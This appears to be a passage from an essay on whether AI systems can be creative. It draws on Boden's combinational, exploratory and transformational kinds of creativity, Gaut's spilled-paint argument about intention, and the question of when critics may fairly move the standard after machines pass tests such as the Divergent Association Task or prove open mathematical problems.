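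In the modern version of the objection, the credit belongs to the people who wrote the training program, chose the data and typed the prompt. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, reply that none of these people can foresee what the model will produce. That seems right about most chatbot output, but it is less convincing when a person steers the model closely, as Levent Alpöge did during part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

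### Combining, exploring and transforming

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden thought arguments like this one are weaker because they treat creativity as a single thing. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three kinds.

Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a cartoonist draws a finance minister as a vulture. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing style, as Bach did when he wrote preludes and fugues in every major and minor key. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Boden says the deepest cases involve a thought that the person could not have had before, given their way of thinking. For example, geometers assumed for about two thousand years that exactly one line through a point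 off a given line runs parallel to it, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed a geometry without that assumption in the 1820s.

Boden claimed in 2009 that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. Recent results make her claim easier to believe for the first two. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture combined a problem about dots on a sheet of paper with algebraic number theory. ChatGPT explored a style when it was trained further on one novelist's books and wrote new passages that expert readers judged more faithful to the novelist than human imitations. In Boden's scheme, people who complain that models "only recombine" are granting them one kind of creativity and denying them the other two.

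Transformational creativity is harder to judge. The nearest case may be the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which according to Dana Moshkovitz contained a code unlike any she knew. But a new object that obeys the usual rules of mathematics does not change them. It may take years to see whether the code changes how other mathematicians work, as it did with the work of Bolyai and Lobachevsky. Transformational creativity is also a poor way to distinguish humans from machines, since almost no humans ever show it.

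### The spilled paint

Boden's three kinds of creativity describe how new ideas relate to old ones, but they don't settle whether a machine that has such ideas is creative or only looks it. The psychologist Teresa Amabile thinks the question needs no special treatment for machines. In her view, a product is creative if judges find it new and suitable for its purpose, and they shouldn't need to know where it came from. Many philosophers think the process that produced it matters too.

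Pearson and colleagues describe the philosopher Berys Gaut's example of someone who walks through a studio and knocks over some paint, which lands on a canvas and happens to make a beautiful, original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but the visitor hasn't been creative. Gaut and others conclude that creativity requires intention. The psychologist Mark Runco agrees, and calls what machines do "pseudo-creativity". Another argument is that "creative" is a word of praise, and praise makes sense only for those responsible for what they do.

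The argument from praise is weaker than it seems, because we also praise a good knife. When we do, we mean that it does its job well, and we give it no moral credit for being sharp. Most people probably use "creative" partly like "sharp", to say that someone does something well, and partly like "generous", to give them moral credit.

Gaut's example shows that accidents don't count, but intention is only one way to rule out an accident. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan compares a trained model to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the notes harmonize, and this is not an accident even though the guitar has no intentions. He thinks genes and experience tune songwriters such as Neil Young too, and that they can produce good songs without a conscious plan.

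Pearson and colleagues find this too vague, because a machine that made one fine painting and then broke would have expressed its tuning, and so would a machine that made the same painting forever. They propose that creativity is the ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. On this view, intentions are good evidence of creativity, because someone who says what she is going to paint and then paints it is unlikely to have been lucky. Repeated success is also evidence. If Gaut's visitor knocked over paint every week and left a masterpiece each time, we would stop calling it an accident, whatever the visitor said about it.

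This handles spilled paint better than a strict requirement of intention. The rest of their case is weaker. They want a theory of creativity that fits how people use the word, and they show that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017. As they admit, the phrase can appear in a sentence denying that creative AI exists. It may also just mean AI for creative work, as "creative industries" does. When Loakman and Lin asked the public directly, three quarters gave the strongest possible no.

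Some people think creativity requires thoughts and feelings as well as intention. In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing quoted this and pointed out that nobody can feel another person's thoughts either. In practice, we assume a poet understood what she wrote if she can give good answers to questions about it, such as why she compared someone to a summer's day and whether a spring day would have done as well. Current chatbots can answer such questions, which will satisfy people who agree with Turing but not those who agree with Jefferson.

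How much a creator's life experience matters also depends on the kind of work. A memoir is fake if its author has never lived, but readers don't expect crime writers to have committed murder.

### When it is fair to move the standard

Monin is impatient with people who respond to each advance by saying, as Simmons quotes him, "Oh, that's not real intelligence, it's just mimicry and pattern matching". He points out that people also learn by imitation. He accuses critics of setting a test and then, when a machine passes it, saying it was never the right test. Critics often do this, but sometimes they are right about the test.

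Suppose a school picks pupils for its writing class with a vocabulary test, because children who know many words usually write well. A boy memorizes the dictionary and gets full marks, but his stories are terrible. The school can fairly turn him down because it wanted good writers from the start and used the test only as a stand-in, but it would be unfair to reject him by adding a new requirement, such as neat handwriting.

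Moving the standard is fair if the old test was only a stand-in for something else and the critics already held the new criterion before the machine passed. Both conditions are needed, because without the second, a critic could call any test a stand-in as soon as a machine passes it.

It is clearly fair to disregard a machine's high score on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten unrelated nouns. The test was only ever a stand-in for the ability to have good ideas, and it doesn't work as one for machines, since nouns picked at random outscore the language models. The criterion that replaces it, that ideas must be worthwhile as well as new, is decades older than the models.

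By the same reasoning, a low score isn't evidence against a machine's creativity. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, used the heading "Creative talent triumphs" for a report that the top tenth of people beat every model on the DAT. Anyone who dismisses the test when models beat the average person can't consistently celebrate that result.

Ratings of stories by readers who don't know the author are harder to interpret, because readers' opinions are partly a proxy for a story's quality and partly what makes it good. A story meant only to entertain succeeds if readers enjoy it. Anyone who claimed that machines couldn't write short stories people enjoy as much as human ones was wrong, even if the machine felt nothing.

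Critics who always cared about the feeling behind a work are in a better position. Jefferson made his demand in 1949, long before any machine could write a passable sonnet, so people did not invent it as an excuse after ChatGPT. But the critic must already have held that view. A reader who praises a story for its emotional truth, learns that AI wrote it and then decides that emotional truth requires a human author has not met the second condition.

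It is also fair to ask a machine for a good novel, because a 350-word story is a small sample of what fiction writers do, and readers expected more of novelists long before chatbots existed.

Critics of machine creativity have their weakest case in mathematics, because a proof of an open problem is itself the solution. The proofs that language models produced in 2026 refuted the claim that they could never discover anything new. Some critics now reply that these proofs only connect existing ideas, but mathematicians didn't count that against similar proofs by people.

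Two other criteria are better. Mathematicians want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, and many complained that the first proof of the four-color theorem, which relied on a computer in 1976, did not. They also value choosing good problems. Before the autumn's proofs, the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams, who belongs to a project called First Proof that tests AI on problems whose solutions haven't yet been published, told The Washington Post that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling conjectures out of a box and trying to prove them. Both criteria are fair because they predate the autumn's proofs. They support the claim that machines don't yet do everything mathematicians do, but not the claim that machines discover nothing.

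Critics could make the next dispute easier to settle by saying in advance what a machine would have to do. To show that it can choose problems, for example, a machine might have to pose a conjecture that specialists who don't know its source think is worth several years of their time.
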